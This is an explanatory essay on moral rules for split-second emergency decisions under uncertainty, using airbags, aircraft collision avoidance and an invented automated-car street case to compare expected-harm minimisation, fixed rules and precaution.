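# Moral rules for split-second emergency decisions under uncertainty

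## What a split-second decision is, and what "right" means when the outcome is unknown

A split-second emergency decision is a choice between dangerous options that a person or a machine has to make before anyone could think it over. For example, a child may run out from between parked cars in front of a driver, or an airliner's warning system may detect another aircraft approaching at the same altitude. The options differ in who may get hurt and how badly, and nobody can be sure at the time how any of them will turn out.

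People handle split-second emergencies by reflex and training, and others tend to judge them leniently afterwards. But an engineer who programs an automated car to brake or swerve makes the choice long before the emergency, and can fairly be expected to justify it to the people it affects. This raises the question of whether anyone can write moral rules for such decisions. The three main candidates are to minimise expected harm, weighting each possible harm by its probability; to set fixed rules that name the action for each type of situation; and to take precautions against the worst outcomes without relying on exact probabilities. How well each works depends on how much time there is, what the agent doesn't know, and what it means to call a choice right before the outcome is known.

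### How long a split second is

A slower, better-informed decision can do more harm than a quick one, as airbags show. According to Bosch's undated web page *Electronic airbag control unit*, the trigger algorithm needs ten milliseconds to tell a severe collision from hard braking, a bump into a parked car or a jumped kerb, and the bag is full within 30 milliseconds. Consistent with this, *Preliminary injury risk estimation for occupants involved in frontal crashes* (Qiu, Su and colleagues, 2020) reports an average deployment time of 22 milliseconds in data recorders from 37 real collisions, with hardly any above 60. In the paper's 84 computer simulations of frontal crashes, delays of up to 20 milliseconds made little difference to head and chest injuries, but longer delays made them progressively worse.

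Drivers are roughly a hundred times slower than the airbag algorithm. The usual measure is brake reaction time, the time from the appearance of a hazard to the start of braking. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) reports figures from a much-cited review by Green: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully expects the event, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as a sudden intrusion into the car's path. Individuals vary a good deal around these values, and a University of Idaho highway-engineering page gives a range from under one second for an alert driver to 3.5 seconds for others.

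Markkula and colleagues doubt that a single reaction time fits every emergency. They analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic and found that drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the situation became urgent, and sooner when it was more urgent. They measured urgency by how fast the vehicle ahead was growing in the driver's field of view. They disagree with Green partly about when to start timing. He starts at the first sign of the hazard and they start when the danger becomes visually pressing, but by either measure the driver reacts without reasoning. When a pedestrian steps out close to the bumper, the two moments nearly coincide, so the shorter times may be the better guide, although rear-end conflicts are not direct evidence about pedestrians.

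*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, a system designed to replace TCAS, the collision-warning equipment that large airliners carry. Once per second, ACAS X takes in new sensor measurements, estimates where the aircraft are and selects what advice, if any, to give the pilot. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to respond. That is long by the standards of a car crash, but the pilot's task in that time is to follow a spoken instruction, such as "Climb, Climb", rather than to weigh options.

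People often say that all these systems decide "in milliseconds", though strictly the phrase fits only the airbag. The decisions take from a hundredth of a second to a second or so, and the loose usage makes no moral difference because nobody can deliberate that quickly.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Philosophers have often approached emergencies through the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is far from a real collision, because it treats the deaths as certain, offers only two options, and often leaves out how the danger arose. A car can take any of a continuous range of paths, and none of them has a guaranteed result.

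Decision theorists distinguish three ways of not knowing an outcome. Under *risk*, the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, the agent knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Under *ignorance*, the agent doesn't know all the possible outcomes. In everyday speech, people call all three "uncertainty".

Risk has a standard mathematical model. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. The model has two possible worlds, one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which the pedestrian stays put. Each action open to the car, such as swerving or carrying on, leads to a definite outcome in each world. Every outcome *x* gets a number *u*(*x*) for its moral value, and every world *ω* gets a number *cr*(*ω*)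 between 0 and 1 for how strongly the car's information supports it. The best-known decision rule then selects the action with the highest value of

*cr*(*ω*₁)·*u*(*x*₁) + *cr*(*ω*₂)·*u*(*x*₂) + …

with one term for each world. If the numbers measure harm instead of value, the same sum gives the expected harm of the action, and the lowest total wins.

Keeling reports Nyholm and Smids's view that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, so car designers can learn little from trolley cases. He replies that the sum above includes both probabilities and *u*. Somebody has to decide what *u* measures (whether it counts only injuries, for instance, or also the difference between killing a person and letting a person die), and cases with known outcomes are a good place to work that out. This reply is sound, but it doesn't address what to do with the probabilities,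 which is the problem emergencies raise most sharply.

*The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) gives a medical example of uncertainty. Harry, a physician, has a patient with a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. The tremor may clear up or persist whichever he chooses, but the patient might lose the use of a foot without treatment, the left hand with one treatment, or the right hand with the other. Smith values the worst cases at −30 for no treatment and −110 and −160 for the two treatments. Harry knows the possible outcomes but cannot estimate their probabilities, so he cannot calculate any option's expected value.

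Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because anyone who can describe the missing outcome is no longer ignorant of it. But software can be in a similar position when its model omits something its makers could have foreseen. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace a weakness of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, to its fixed assumptions about how pilots respond. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb, and the aircraft collided with another whose pilot was following TCAS. Reversing the advice would have prevented the collision, but TCAS did not do so.

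Real emergencies mix the three. Engineers can measure how noisy a sensor is and treat its errors as risk. Other people's behaviour is harder to quantify, and a probability based on thin data falls somewhere between risk and uncertainty, even if it is stated precisely.

### What an agent ought to do on the evidence

*Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* gives an example that separates two senses of "ought". A drug would in fact cure a patient, but everything the doctor is in a position to know suggests that it would kill. The doctor ought to give the drug relative to the facts, but ought not to relative to the evidence. The second sense, the *evidence-relative ought*, concerns what an agent should do given the evidence available, as opposed to what would turn out best.

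The doctor in that example is misinformed, but in a more surprising case the doctor makes no mistake. Smith credits the case's structure to Donald Regan and its best-known form to the philosopher Frank Jackson. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) defends the view that acting well means aiming at what is likely to have good results. Smith takes the version below, including its numbers, from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman.

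Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B will certainly relieve it in part. One of drugs A and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and on Jill's evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. If she gives him nothing, the complaint will be permanent.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Value | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
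| Drug A | Complete cure, or death | 50, or −100 | 0.5 each | −25 |
| Drug B | Partial cure | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure, or death | 50, or −100 | 0.5 each | −25 |
| No drug | Permanent complaint | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Jill should surely prescribe drug B. It is her best choice on the evidence, even though she already knows it will not turn out to be the best one for John. One of the other bottles holds a complete cure, but she cannot tell which. Guessing would be a poor bet, because compared with prescribing drug B she would either gain 10 points or lose 140.

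The example doesn't rule out gambling in other circumstances. Jill ought to choose drug B because it gives John most of the benefit of a full cure. If B were worth only 5 points and the wrong drug did nothing, A and C would each have an expected value of 25, and Jill ought to gamble on one of them.

Philosophers disagree about how much the case proves. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, compares three accounts of moral obligation: that an agent ought to do what is actually best, what the agent believes to be best, or what is prospectively best, given the evidence. He thinks only one can be correct. If Jill asked a well-informed adviser what to do and heard that she objectively ought to give one drug, subjectively a second and prospectively a third, she would be right to complain that she still had no answer. Zimmerman also holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what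 she believes to be wrong. As Smith reconstructs the argument, a conscientious Jill gives drug B, which is certainly wrong on the first account, so Zimmerman rejects that account in favor of the third, which recommends drug B.

Smith first objects that Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk acting wrongly, however high the risk. It is odd that Jill may give drug B when she is 99.998 per cent sure that it is wrong, but not when she is certain. Her second objection is about Harry. Suppose a reliable senior colleague tells him, without giving figures, that leaving the tremor untreated does not maximise expected value. Harry still does not know which treatment does. A careful doctor might well leave the tremor alone rather than gamble with one of the patient's hands. He would then be doing what he knows to be wrong on the prospective account, just as Jill does what she knows to be wrong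 on the objective one. If Zimmerman's argument refutes the objective account, it also refutes his own. Smith concludes that this style of argument cannot single out any one account of obligation; she is not arguing that people should always guard against the worst case.

The second objection is stronger. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug B, including those who say that in some other sense she "ought" to give the drug that cures. In practice, nobody can build a car that does whatever will turn out best, so anyone who sets a policy for one has to use the evidence-relative ought. But Harry's case shows that following this ought is not the same as maximising expected value. When the evidence supplies no probabilities, the agent still has to act, and philosophers can accept the evidence-relative ought while disagreeing about what it requires.

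### Criteria, procedures and policies

Smith adds in a footnote that some agents will lack the time or skill to work out what is best in prospect, even from information they already have. In a split second, nobody has the time. So it helps to separate two things a moral theory might provide. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone could reason from it at the time. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent or machine uses to choose.

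The criterion for a right decision can be completely different from the procedure for making it. For an airbag, the criterion is to spare the people in the car as much injury as possible. The procedure is to classify the collision from acceleration, yaw-rate and pressure readings, then fire the bag or hold it back. Likewise, a person might accept that the right act is the one with the least expected harm and still train drivers simply to brake, because they think drivers who try to calculate expected harm will do worse. The objection that nobody can add up probabilities in a third of a second therefore applies to expected harm as a procedure for human drivers, but not as a criterion. A procedure's speed also does not count for much by itself, since someone still has to show that it produces the right acts.

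A moral judgement can be about a single act or a policy that covers many acts. Rule-consequentialism, as Zimmerman describes it, ranks an act by the results of general adherence to the rule that covers it, not by the results of the act itself. A driver in an emergency performs one act and will probably never face the same situation again, whereas a manufacturer's decision applies to many cases. Bosch has built more than 250 million airbag control units, and the trigger logic in a given model works the same way in every car that carries it. ACAS X consults a table that its designers computed beforehand, and does so again every second.

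Luck evens out over that many repetitions. A driver may well succeed with a single risky manoeuvre, but a policy of making them will eventually hurt someone, and its designer can know this in advance without knowing who it will be. A good long-run record counts in favour of a policy, but whether it adequately justifies the policy to the person who gets hurt is a moral question that we cannot settle from the record.

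### The street case

An invented example, the street case, combines these ideas. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real danger.

An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and covers 4.17 metres in that time, which leaves 9.83 metres for braking. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need a little over two metres more than that to stop. It hits the pedestrian at √(13.89² − 2 × 8 × 9.83), or about 6 metres per second (roughly 21 km/h).

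A human driver would do much worse. At 50 km/h the car reaches the pedestrian in almost exactly one second, so a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react hits the pedestrian at full speed before braking. Even a driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 47 km/h.

The automated car has three options:

- (A) brake and stay in lane;
- (B) brake and swerve into the oncoming lane;
- (C) brake and swerve onto the pavement.

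Either swerve would very probably spare the pedestrian. But there may be a cyclist in the oncoming lane (probability 0.15) or a person on the pavement (probability 0.05) whom the sensors cannot see. The two are never both present, so the probability that neither is there is 0.80. The table gives the harm from each option on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the gravest harm).

| Option | Nobody else there (0.80) | Unseen cyclist (0.15) | Unseen person on the pavement (0.05) |
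|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B: brake and swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| C: brake and swerve onto the pavement | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

This is a case of risk because the story includes the probabilities. If the values 0.15 and 0.05 were unknown, the car's designer would be in Harry's position.

Option A, braking in lane, resembles Jill's drug B in that it is never the least harmful choice. Option B does less harm if nobody else is about or the hidden person is on the pavement, and option C does less harm if the hidden person is the cyclist. Whoever programs the car to brake in lane therefore knows that one of the swerves would have turned out better each time. This resemblance doesn't show that braking is right, because Jill's alternatives were bad bets and the two swerves may not be.

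The people at risk also differ in their involvement in the emergency. The pedestrian stepped into the road and is in the car's path whatever the car does. The cyclist and the person on the pavement are *uninvolved persons*, meaning that they did nothing to create the emergency and are in danger only if the car swerves. The numbers in the table measure how badly each person might be hurt, but they don't reflect this difference.

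## Whether a moral rule can be written before the emergency

Before choosing a policy for the street case, a designer needs to know whether any policy fixed in advance could be defensible. Critics give four main reasons to doubt it:

1. Real dilemmas depend too heavily on the particular situation for anyone to standardise them.
2. No feature of a situation always counts for or against an act, so there are no true moral principles to program.
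3. A car with enough control to choose whom to endanger will hardly ever have to choose.
4. Driving software learns from examples instead of reasoning from explicit rules, so it could not follow a moral rule anyway.

A "rule" in this debate can be a simple instruction, such as "brake and stay in lane", or a formula that the car applies to whatever its sensors detect. If critics show only that every rule is open to moral dispute, engineers can still write one, because most laws are open to moral dispute too. To establish that engineers shouldn't write any rule, critics would have to show that no rule is defensible.

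### 1. Dilemmas depend on the situation

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving, whose report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 8 covers "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission argues that these decisions depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so engineers cannot clearly standardise them or program them to be "ethically unquestionable". It adds that courts judge such cases in retrospect, and may excuse a driver who killed one person to save others, but that nobody can readily turn these judgements into general instructions in advance.

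Unpredictability alone is not much of an obstacle to settling a rule in advance, because the rule can make the verdict depend on what the car detects at the time. The designers of ACAS X could not predict where any two aircraft would meet, but the latest sensor readings determine which entry in its table applies. Similarly, the car's programmers in the street case cannot know whether a cyclist will be in the oncoming lane, but they can write a rule that depends on the probability that one is there.

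Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* goes further, claiming that the right choices on the road depend so much on context that a human engineer may be unable to know them beforehand. A rule can indeed respond only to features that someone thought to include. TCAS had this weakness because its assumptions about pilots were fixed. But engineers can look for such gaps and fill them, so the risk of leaving something out is a reason to keep revising a rule rather than do without one.

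The Commission also standardises some decisions itself. Under Rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew of exceptions, such as damage to a road tanker that then spills its oil, or to equipment that keeps a city's power grid running. It adopted the rule anyway, reasoning that a plausible rule that engineers can build now, and that should reduce accidents in most cases, is better than a more accurate one that they cannot yet build. The same reasoning applies to rules about human lives. Mistakes about lives are graver, which is a reason to demand more of a rule, but people can also die because there is no rule.

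For choices between people, the Commission allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", provided that it lowers the risk for every road user equally. Before an accident nobody knows who the victims will be, so everyone has reason to welcome such programming, just as they have reason to accept a vaccination programme that will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The Commission forbids cars to select victims by age or sex, or to sacrifice uninvolved people. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Since the Commission was not against programming cars for emergencies, Rule 8 is best read as a denial that any rule can settle a choice between lives beyond question.

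The point about hindsight confuses judging a driver with choosing a policy. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) imagine a car with five passengers that meets an oncoming truck and can save them only by swerving into an elderly pedestrian. A human driver would have to decide on the spot. With an automated car, they argue, people make the most morally important decision at the planning stage, and the car merely implements it. They can take months, consult engineers, lawyers and the public, and consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids add in a footnote that the two tasks may call for different principles. Minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify as an aim for programmers than as a standard for judging a driver who had to react at once. If so, designers need not write into code the leniency that courts show drivers who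 had no time to think, because designers do have that time.

Hindsight can also improve the next version of a rule, though usually only after someone has been hurt. The Commission wants an independent public agency to study accidents systematically, and Nyholm and Smids note that manufacturers can revise accident software over time.

The Commission also worries about who may decide. It imagines a highly automated car on a hillside road, with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose between driving over the cliff and risking the children's lives, but in an automated car the programmer has already chosen. The Commission argues that even if the programmer chose correctly, someone else would have made the decision, and people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. This objection applies even to a perfect rule. Leaving the rule out would not answer it, because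 the passenger of a driverless car would still have no chance to choose. The objection better supports giving passengers and the public a say in the rule, or at least telling them what it is.

### 2. No feature always counts the same way

Moral particularists doubt that there are any moral principles to program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they think principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person does not need, and that relying on them can lead to moral mistakes. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, a companion entry, distinguishes a moderate version from a radical one. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that some features, such as having made a promise, always count in favour of an act, although other considerations may outweigh them. He saw no use in seeking exceptionless principles about what to do all things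 considered. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, doubts even the principles Ross accepted, because he thinks a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another.

In driving, the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. If sounding the horn will make a pedestrian freeze, that is a reason to sound it while the pedestrian is still on the kerb, but a reason not to once the pedestrian is in the car's path. A generalist, who thinks that morality rests on principles, would reply that the underlying reason is the same both times, to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a rule can refer to that. Dancy's claim would threaten a rule about harm only if it also held for the underlying reason. This is harder to believe, because it is difficult to think of a traffic emergency in which the fact that a manoeuvre would injure a bystander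 counts in its favour.

Particularists explain what people ought to do in terms of reasons, but they deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine. Berker (2007) argues that these two denials together leave them without a coherent notion of a reason.

Even if particularists can answer this, they give a designer no alternative to a rule. Hooker (1999), criticising the view in *Moral Particularism*, explains that it attracts people because the best decisions often come from sensitive people who attend carefully to details, and because every attempt so far to codify morality as a strictly ranked list of rules has failed. But nobody attends carefully to details in a split second. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that particularism is more than the view that people should not make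 moral decisions "algorithmically". A particularist can accept a programmed rule as the best substitute when nobody can exercise judgement, while denying that the rule states a moral truth.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports two criticisms. Nassim JafariNaimi argues that real ethical situations are deeply uncertain and have wide-ranging consequences, so principles that appear to solve artificial scenarios may fail in similar real ones. This is a good reason to test a rule on realistic cases before trusting it. John Harris objects to machines judging who lives or dies, and says such decisions should come from slow, careful legal and moral deliberation. Slow deliberation is possible only before the emergency, so Harris's demand supports writing a rule in advance, though not one that directs the car at particular kinds of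 people.

Particularists are probably right that any rule simple enough to program will sometimes give the wrong answer, and that the people who write it cannot list all the exceptions. This is a serious drawback, but the alternatives, such as leaving the decision to a frightened driver, also get some cases wrong.

### 3. A car that can choose will not need to

Keeling discusses an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that trolley cases hardly ever arise on the road. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and an agent who can still choose who gets hurt, and Himmelreich thinks these two conditions rarely occur together. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall. At low speed the car has enough control to choose, but hitting the wall would only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian might die, so the harms are not comparable. At a speed high enough to kill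 the passenger, the car probably lacks the control to choose. If the systems that fail in a breakdown tend to fail together, a breakdown is also unlikely to produce a dilemma. Himmelreich presents this argument cautiously because it depends partly on engineering facts.

People who have worked on automated cars put the point more bluntly. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, as saying that the team had encountered nothing close to the trolley problem in millions of automated miles. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the problem a myth because, in theory, an automated car could not get into a situation where it can't prevent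 the accident.

The theory requires very slow driving. In the street case, the car would have stopped in time at 45 km/h instead of 50. But a pedestrian could also step out two metres ahead, and to stop for that person the car would have to pass every parked vehicle at about 13 km/h. Automated cars do have accidents. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026), which is largely sympathetic to the technology, mentions a Waymo that struck a child in January 2026. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (O'Malley, 2026) describes one that collided with a motorbike in south London that June. Waymo has said that it has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone, according to *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (Streetsblog USA, 2025). None of this shows that dilemmas are common, because a car may hit someone through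 a software mistake even when it had a better option.

Chatham's experience is also weak evidence that dilemmas are too rare to matter. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once in every 12 billion miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be about 1,000 a year. Yet a fleet that drove ten million miles would have less than one chance in a thousand of meeting one.

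Himmelreich's argument is about trolley cases. The street case is not one, because the car can still steer, though it cannot stop in time, and each option carries a different mixture of risks. This partial control is enough to create a moral choice. Sebastian Krügel and a co-author argue that automated vehicles distribute risk between road users even in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that "hitting the brakes" does not settle the moral question. A car overtaking a cyclist, for example, can move closer to oncoming lorries, or leave less room and put more of the risk on the cyclist. Himmelreich would agree, since he thinks that ordinary manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, raise the more important moral questions, partly because every car with the same software will perform them the same way.

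*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) uses the physics of braking and steering to reach a conclusion similar to Twohig's. Davnall argues that the best response to every supposed dilemma is the car's best emergency stop, so the car never really faces a dilemma. This may be good advice, but it is also a moral rule written in advance. In the street case, it means braking in lane (option A), and anyone who adopts it owes the pedestrian an explanation of why the car did not swerve onto a pavement that was very probably empty.

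Keeling instead replies to Himmelreich that trolley cases can be informative even if they never happen, just as the ideal gas law helps physicists predict the behaviour of real gases although no gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is surely permissible for the car to brake. If so, a rule that considers only the total harm is mistaken, because it would require the car to kill the motorcyclist. Few engineers will ever need an instruction for this situation, but it can expose a fault in a rule they apply to other situations.

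### 4. Learned systems do not reason from rules

The last argument concerns how driving software works. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a common proposal to construct a trolley case, decide what the car should do in it, and program real cars to do the same. Keeling calls the resulting programs collision optimisation algorithms. One, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chance of survival under each available action and selects the action best for whoever has the lowest chance.

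Himmelreich objects that such proposals assume "top-down" software, in which engineers write explicit rules. Neural networks, now prominent in artificial intelligence, work "bottom-up". Engineers train them on examples, and the finished network contains no rule that anyone could read. Keeling calls this the *impossible deliberation argument* and accepts it as decisive against collision optimisation algorithms. He adds that these algorithms assume too much knowledge, because a car cannot be certain how many people a collision will involve, let alone what chance each has of surviving.

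Keeling may concede too much. A car can act on the probability that someone is hidden from its sensors, as the car in the street case does, and engineers can place explicit limits on a learned system. But the argument rules out any algorithm that needs exact information about who is at risk and what will happen to them.

This objection does not defeat moral rules in general, because a moral theory can provide a criterion for what makes an act right without providing a procedure for deciding what to do. Keeling suggests that philosophers should explain what makes a manoeuvre right or wrong, whether that is harm, fairness, rights or something else, so that engineers can take this into account throughout the design. His example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Roughly, it permits an act that kills one person if the same event saves a larger number, but forbids it if the death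 is merely a means of saving them. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one is therefore permissible, but pushing someone off a bridge to stop it is not. Keeling does not defend the principle, but uses it to show how a criterion could guide engineers even if their software never reasons about means and ends. If simulations showed the car sometimes saving people by ramming someone else, as in the motorcyclist case, the engineers would know that something was wrong.

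Engineers can apply a criterion to a learned system by choosing its training examples, deciding which results count as errors and how heavily to penalise them, and setting the tests it has to pass. All of this requires a criterion definite enough to check a manoeuvre against. "Be fair to everyone" would not affect the software until someone said what it meant for a car that has to brake or swerve.

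A car whose designers leave out moral questions still has a policy. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) points out that a car will react in some way to an unavoidable accident, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it follows from how the car drives. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* makes the same point about responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a distance around the car. The rules do not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, because there would be no collisions if everyone followed them, but a car that follows them will still do something when one occurs. A network trained only on ordinary driving would also react in the street case, and its makers might not know how until it happened.

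Nyholm and Smids call the failure to program a car for emergencies "an unacceptable omission", because it means knowingly giving up responsibility for what happens in traffic. Some people may prefer an unplanned outcome because nobody has singled out the victim. That defence is weak if the designers could have tested the software in simulation to find out whom it endangers, because releasing it without doing so is also a choice.

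### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare had a theory of how people can decide in advance how to act in an emergency. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people act on fairly simple principles learned from upbringing and experience. These principles are for stressful situations that leave no time for further thought. They also guard against self-deception, because people in trouble easily convince themselves that a convenient lie will do more good than harm. At the critical level, people examine a case impartially and in as much detail as they like, to settle conflicts between their intuitive principles and ask whether those principles are the right ones to have.

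Hare uses driving to show why people need simple principles. A driver who had learned no habits would have to work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Hare then considers the objection that no two situations are exactly alike, which is close to what both the Commission and the particularists say. He agrees that new situations differ from old ones and that the differences may matter. This means people need more than simple principles, but they still need those principles. The objection has no force in critical thinking, because a person can describe a case fully and ask what should happen in every case exactly like it, including imaginary ones in which they are somebody else. In the street case, the car's designer can do this by imagining being the pedestrian, the cyclist and the person on the pavement in turn.

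Hare believes that critical thinking leads to the same judgements as act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results for everyone affected. A designer can accept Hare's two levels of thinking without accepting this. Someone who thinks that people have rights against being harmed, even for the greater good, can also consider in advance which habits would best respect those rights.

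The theory needs some adjustment for machines. Hare wants intuitive principles to be simple partly because people cannot learn very complicated ones. This reason carries less weight for software, which can store far more detail, as the ACAS X table does. His other reason, that a principle has to be general enough to cover new situations, still holds. The danger of self-serving reasoning now arises during design instead of during the emergency, because a manufacturer may be tempted to favour the people who buy its cars. More time to think does not remove that temptation, which is why the Commission wants the guidance for programming cars to be public and reviewed by an independent body.

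People can still object to a rule that its designers were right to adopt. Hare recalls the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander must either let an enemy submarine escape to sink more ships or drop depth charges that will kill the survivors in the water. He drops them and feels anguish. Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none, but the anguish does not show that he chose wrongly. Similarly, the family of a person hit by an automated car may have a serious complaint even if no better rule was available. The Commission is therefore right that nobody can write an ethically unquestionable rule, but drivers' decisions do not meet that standard either. A designer can reasonably aim for a rule that has known faults but is still better than the other available policies, including whatever the software would do by default.

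## Minimising expected harm

A policy of minimising expected harm always produces an answer, and after a crash an investigator can check the numbers to find which one was wrong. Its weaknesses are the sources of those numbers and the considerations that a figure for total expected harm omits.

### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the options open to the car.
2. Estimate the probability of each situation the car might be in.
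3. Score the harm that each option would cause in each situation.
4. For each option, multiply every score by its probability and add up the results.
5. Pick the option with the lowest total.

The street case already supplies the options, probabilities and scores, which leaves only the arithmetic.

| Option | Sum | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.80 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.18 | 0.18 |
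| B: brake and swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.11 |
| C: brake and swerve onto the pavement | 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.93 | 0.075 |

Under this policy, the car should swerve onto the pavement (option C). Option C has the worst single outcome in the example, a harm of 0.93, but that outcome is unlikely enough that C still has the lowest expected harm.

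A computer can do these sums almost instantly, but scoring the harms is harder. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen suggests that engineers could sort harms into perhaps five classes, from death and serious permanent disability down to damage to replaceable property. They could then use crash data to estimate how likely each class is for a given speed, angle and point of impact. The car would first look for a path on which nobody was likely to die, and would compare lesser injuries only once the chance of a death was negligible.

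Ranking harms in this way gives different answers from adding them up, because in a sum enough small harms outweigh a serious one. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that will destroy a thousand people's parked cars. He thinks the driver should set off the rockslide, and so he counts a harm only if it is serious enough relative to the others at stake. This problem doesn't arise in the street case because the serious harms there are all injuries to a single person.

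### How fragile the answer is

Option C wins largely because the chance of someone being on the pavement is only 5 per cent. Call this chance *q*, and keep the chance of a cyclist at 15 per cent. Swerving onto the pavement does 0.03 of harm if nobody is there and 0.90 more if somebody is, so its expected harm is

0.03 + 0.90*q*

The totals for the other two options stay at 0.11 and 0.18 whatever *q* is. Option C therefore has a higher total than B once *q* passes 0.08/0.90, or about 9 per cent, and a higher total than A once it passes 0.15/0.90, or about 17 per cent. Even then, the oncoming lane still has a lower total than braking in lane. Braking is the best option only if the probability of the cyclist is also higher than the example assumes, above about 27 per cent.

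Telling a 5 per cent rate from a 9 per cent rate takes a lot of data. If engineers checked 100 similar pavements and found people on five of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent. If they checked 1,000 and found people on the same proportion, the range would narrow to roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent. That estimate would apply only to pavements like the ones they checked, and the same street is much busier when a school lets out than at midnight.

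Small errors do little damage when the options are nearly tied, though. If the true chance is 10 per cent and the car swerves onto the pavement anyway, the expected harm is 0.12, compared with 0.11 for the best alternative. If the true chance is 30 per cent, as it might be on a shopping street, the expected harm is 0.30, nearly three times that of the best alternative. Designers should therefore worry more about places where their estimate is badly wrong than about the exact figure.

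The harm scores matter just as much. If hitting the pedestrian at 21 km/h scored less than 0.075 instead of 0.18, braking in lane would minimise expected harm. Crash data can show how often such a collision breaks a leg or kills, but somebody still has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

### When to act on an alarm

Many emergency systems, such as airbag controllers and automatic brakes, can only act or do nothing. For these systems, minimising expected harm reduces to a single threshold.

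Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm from acting when there is no danger, and let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning the additional harm from doing nothing when there is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

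*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the system should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If a miss is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

A system with a 1 per cent threshold can look unreliable even when it is working properly, because about 99 in 100 of the alarms that only just reach the threshold are false. The system is still right to act on them. But people who get tired of false alarms may switch it off, so designers should include that risk in *F*.

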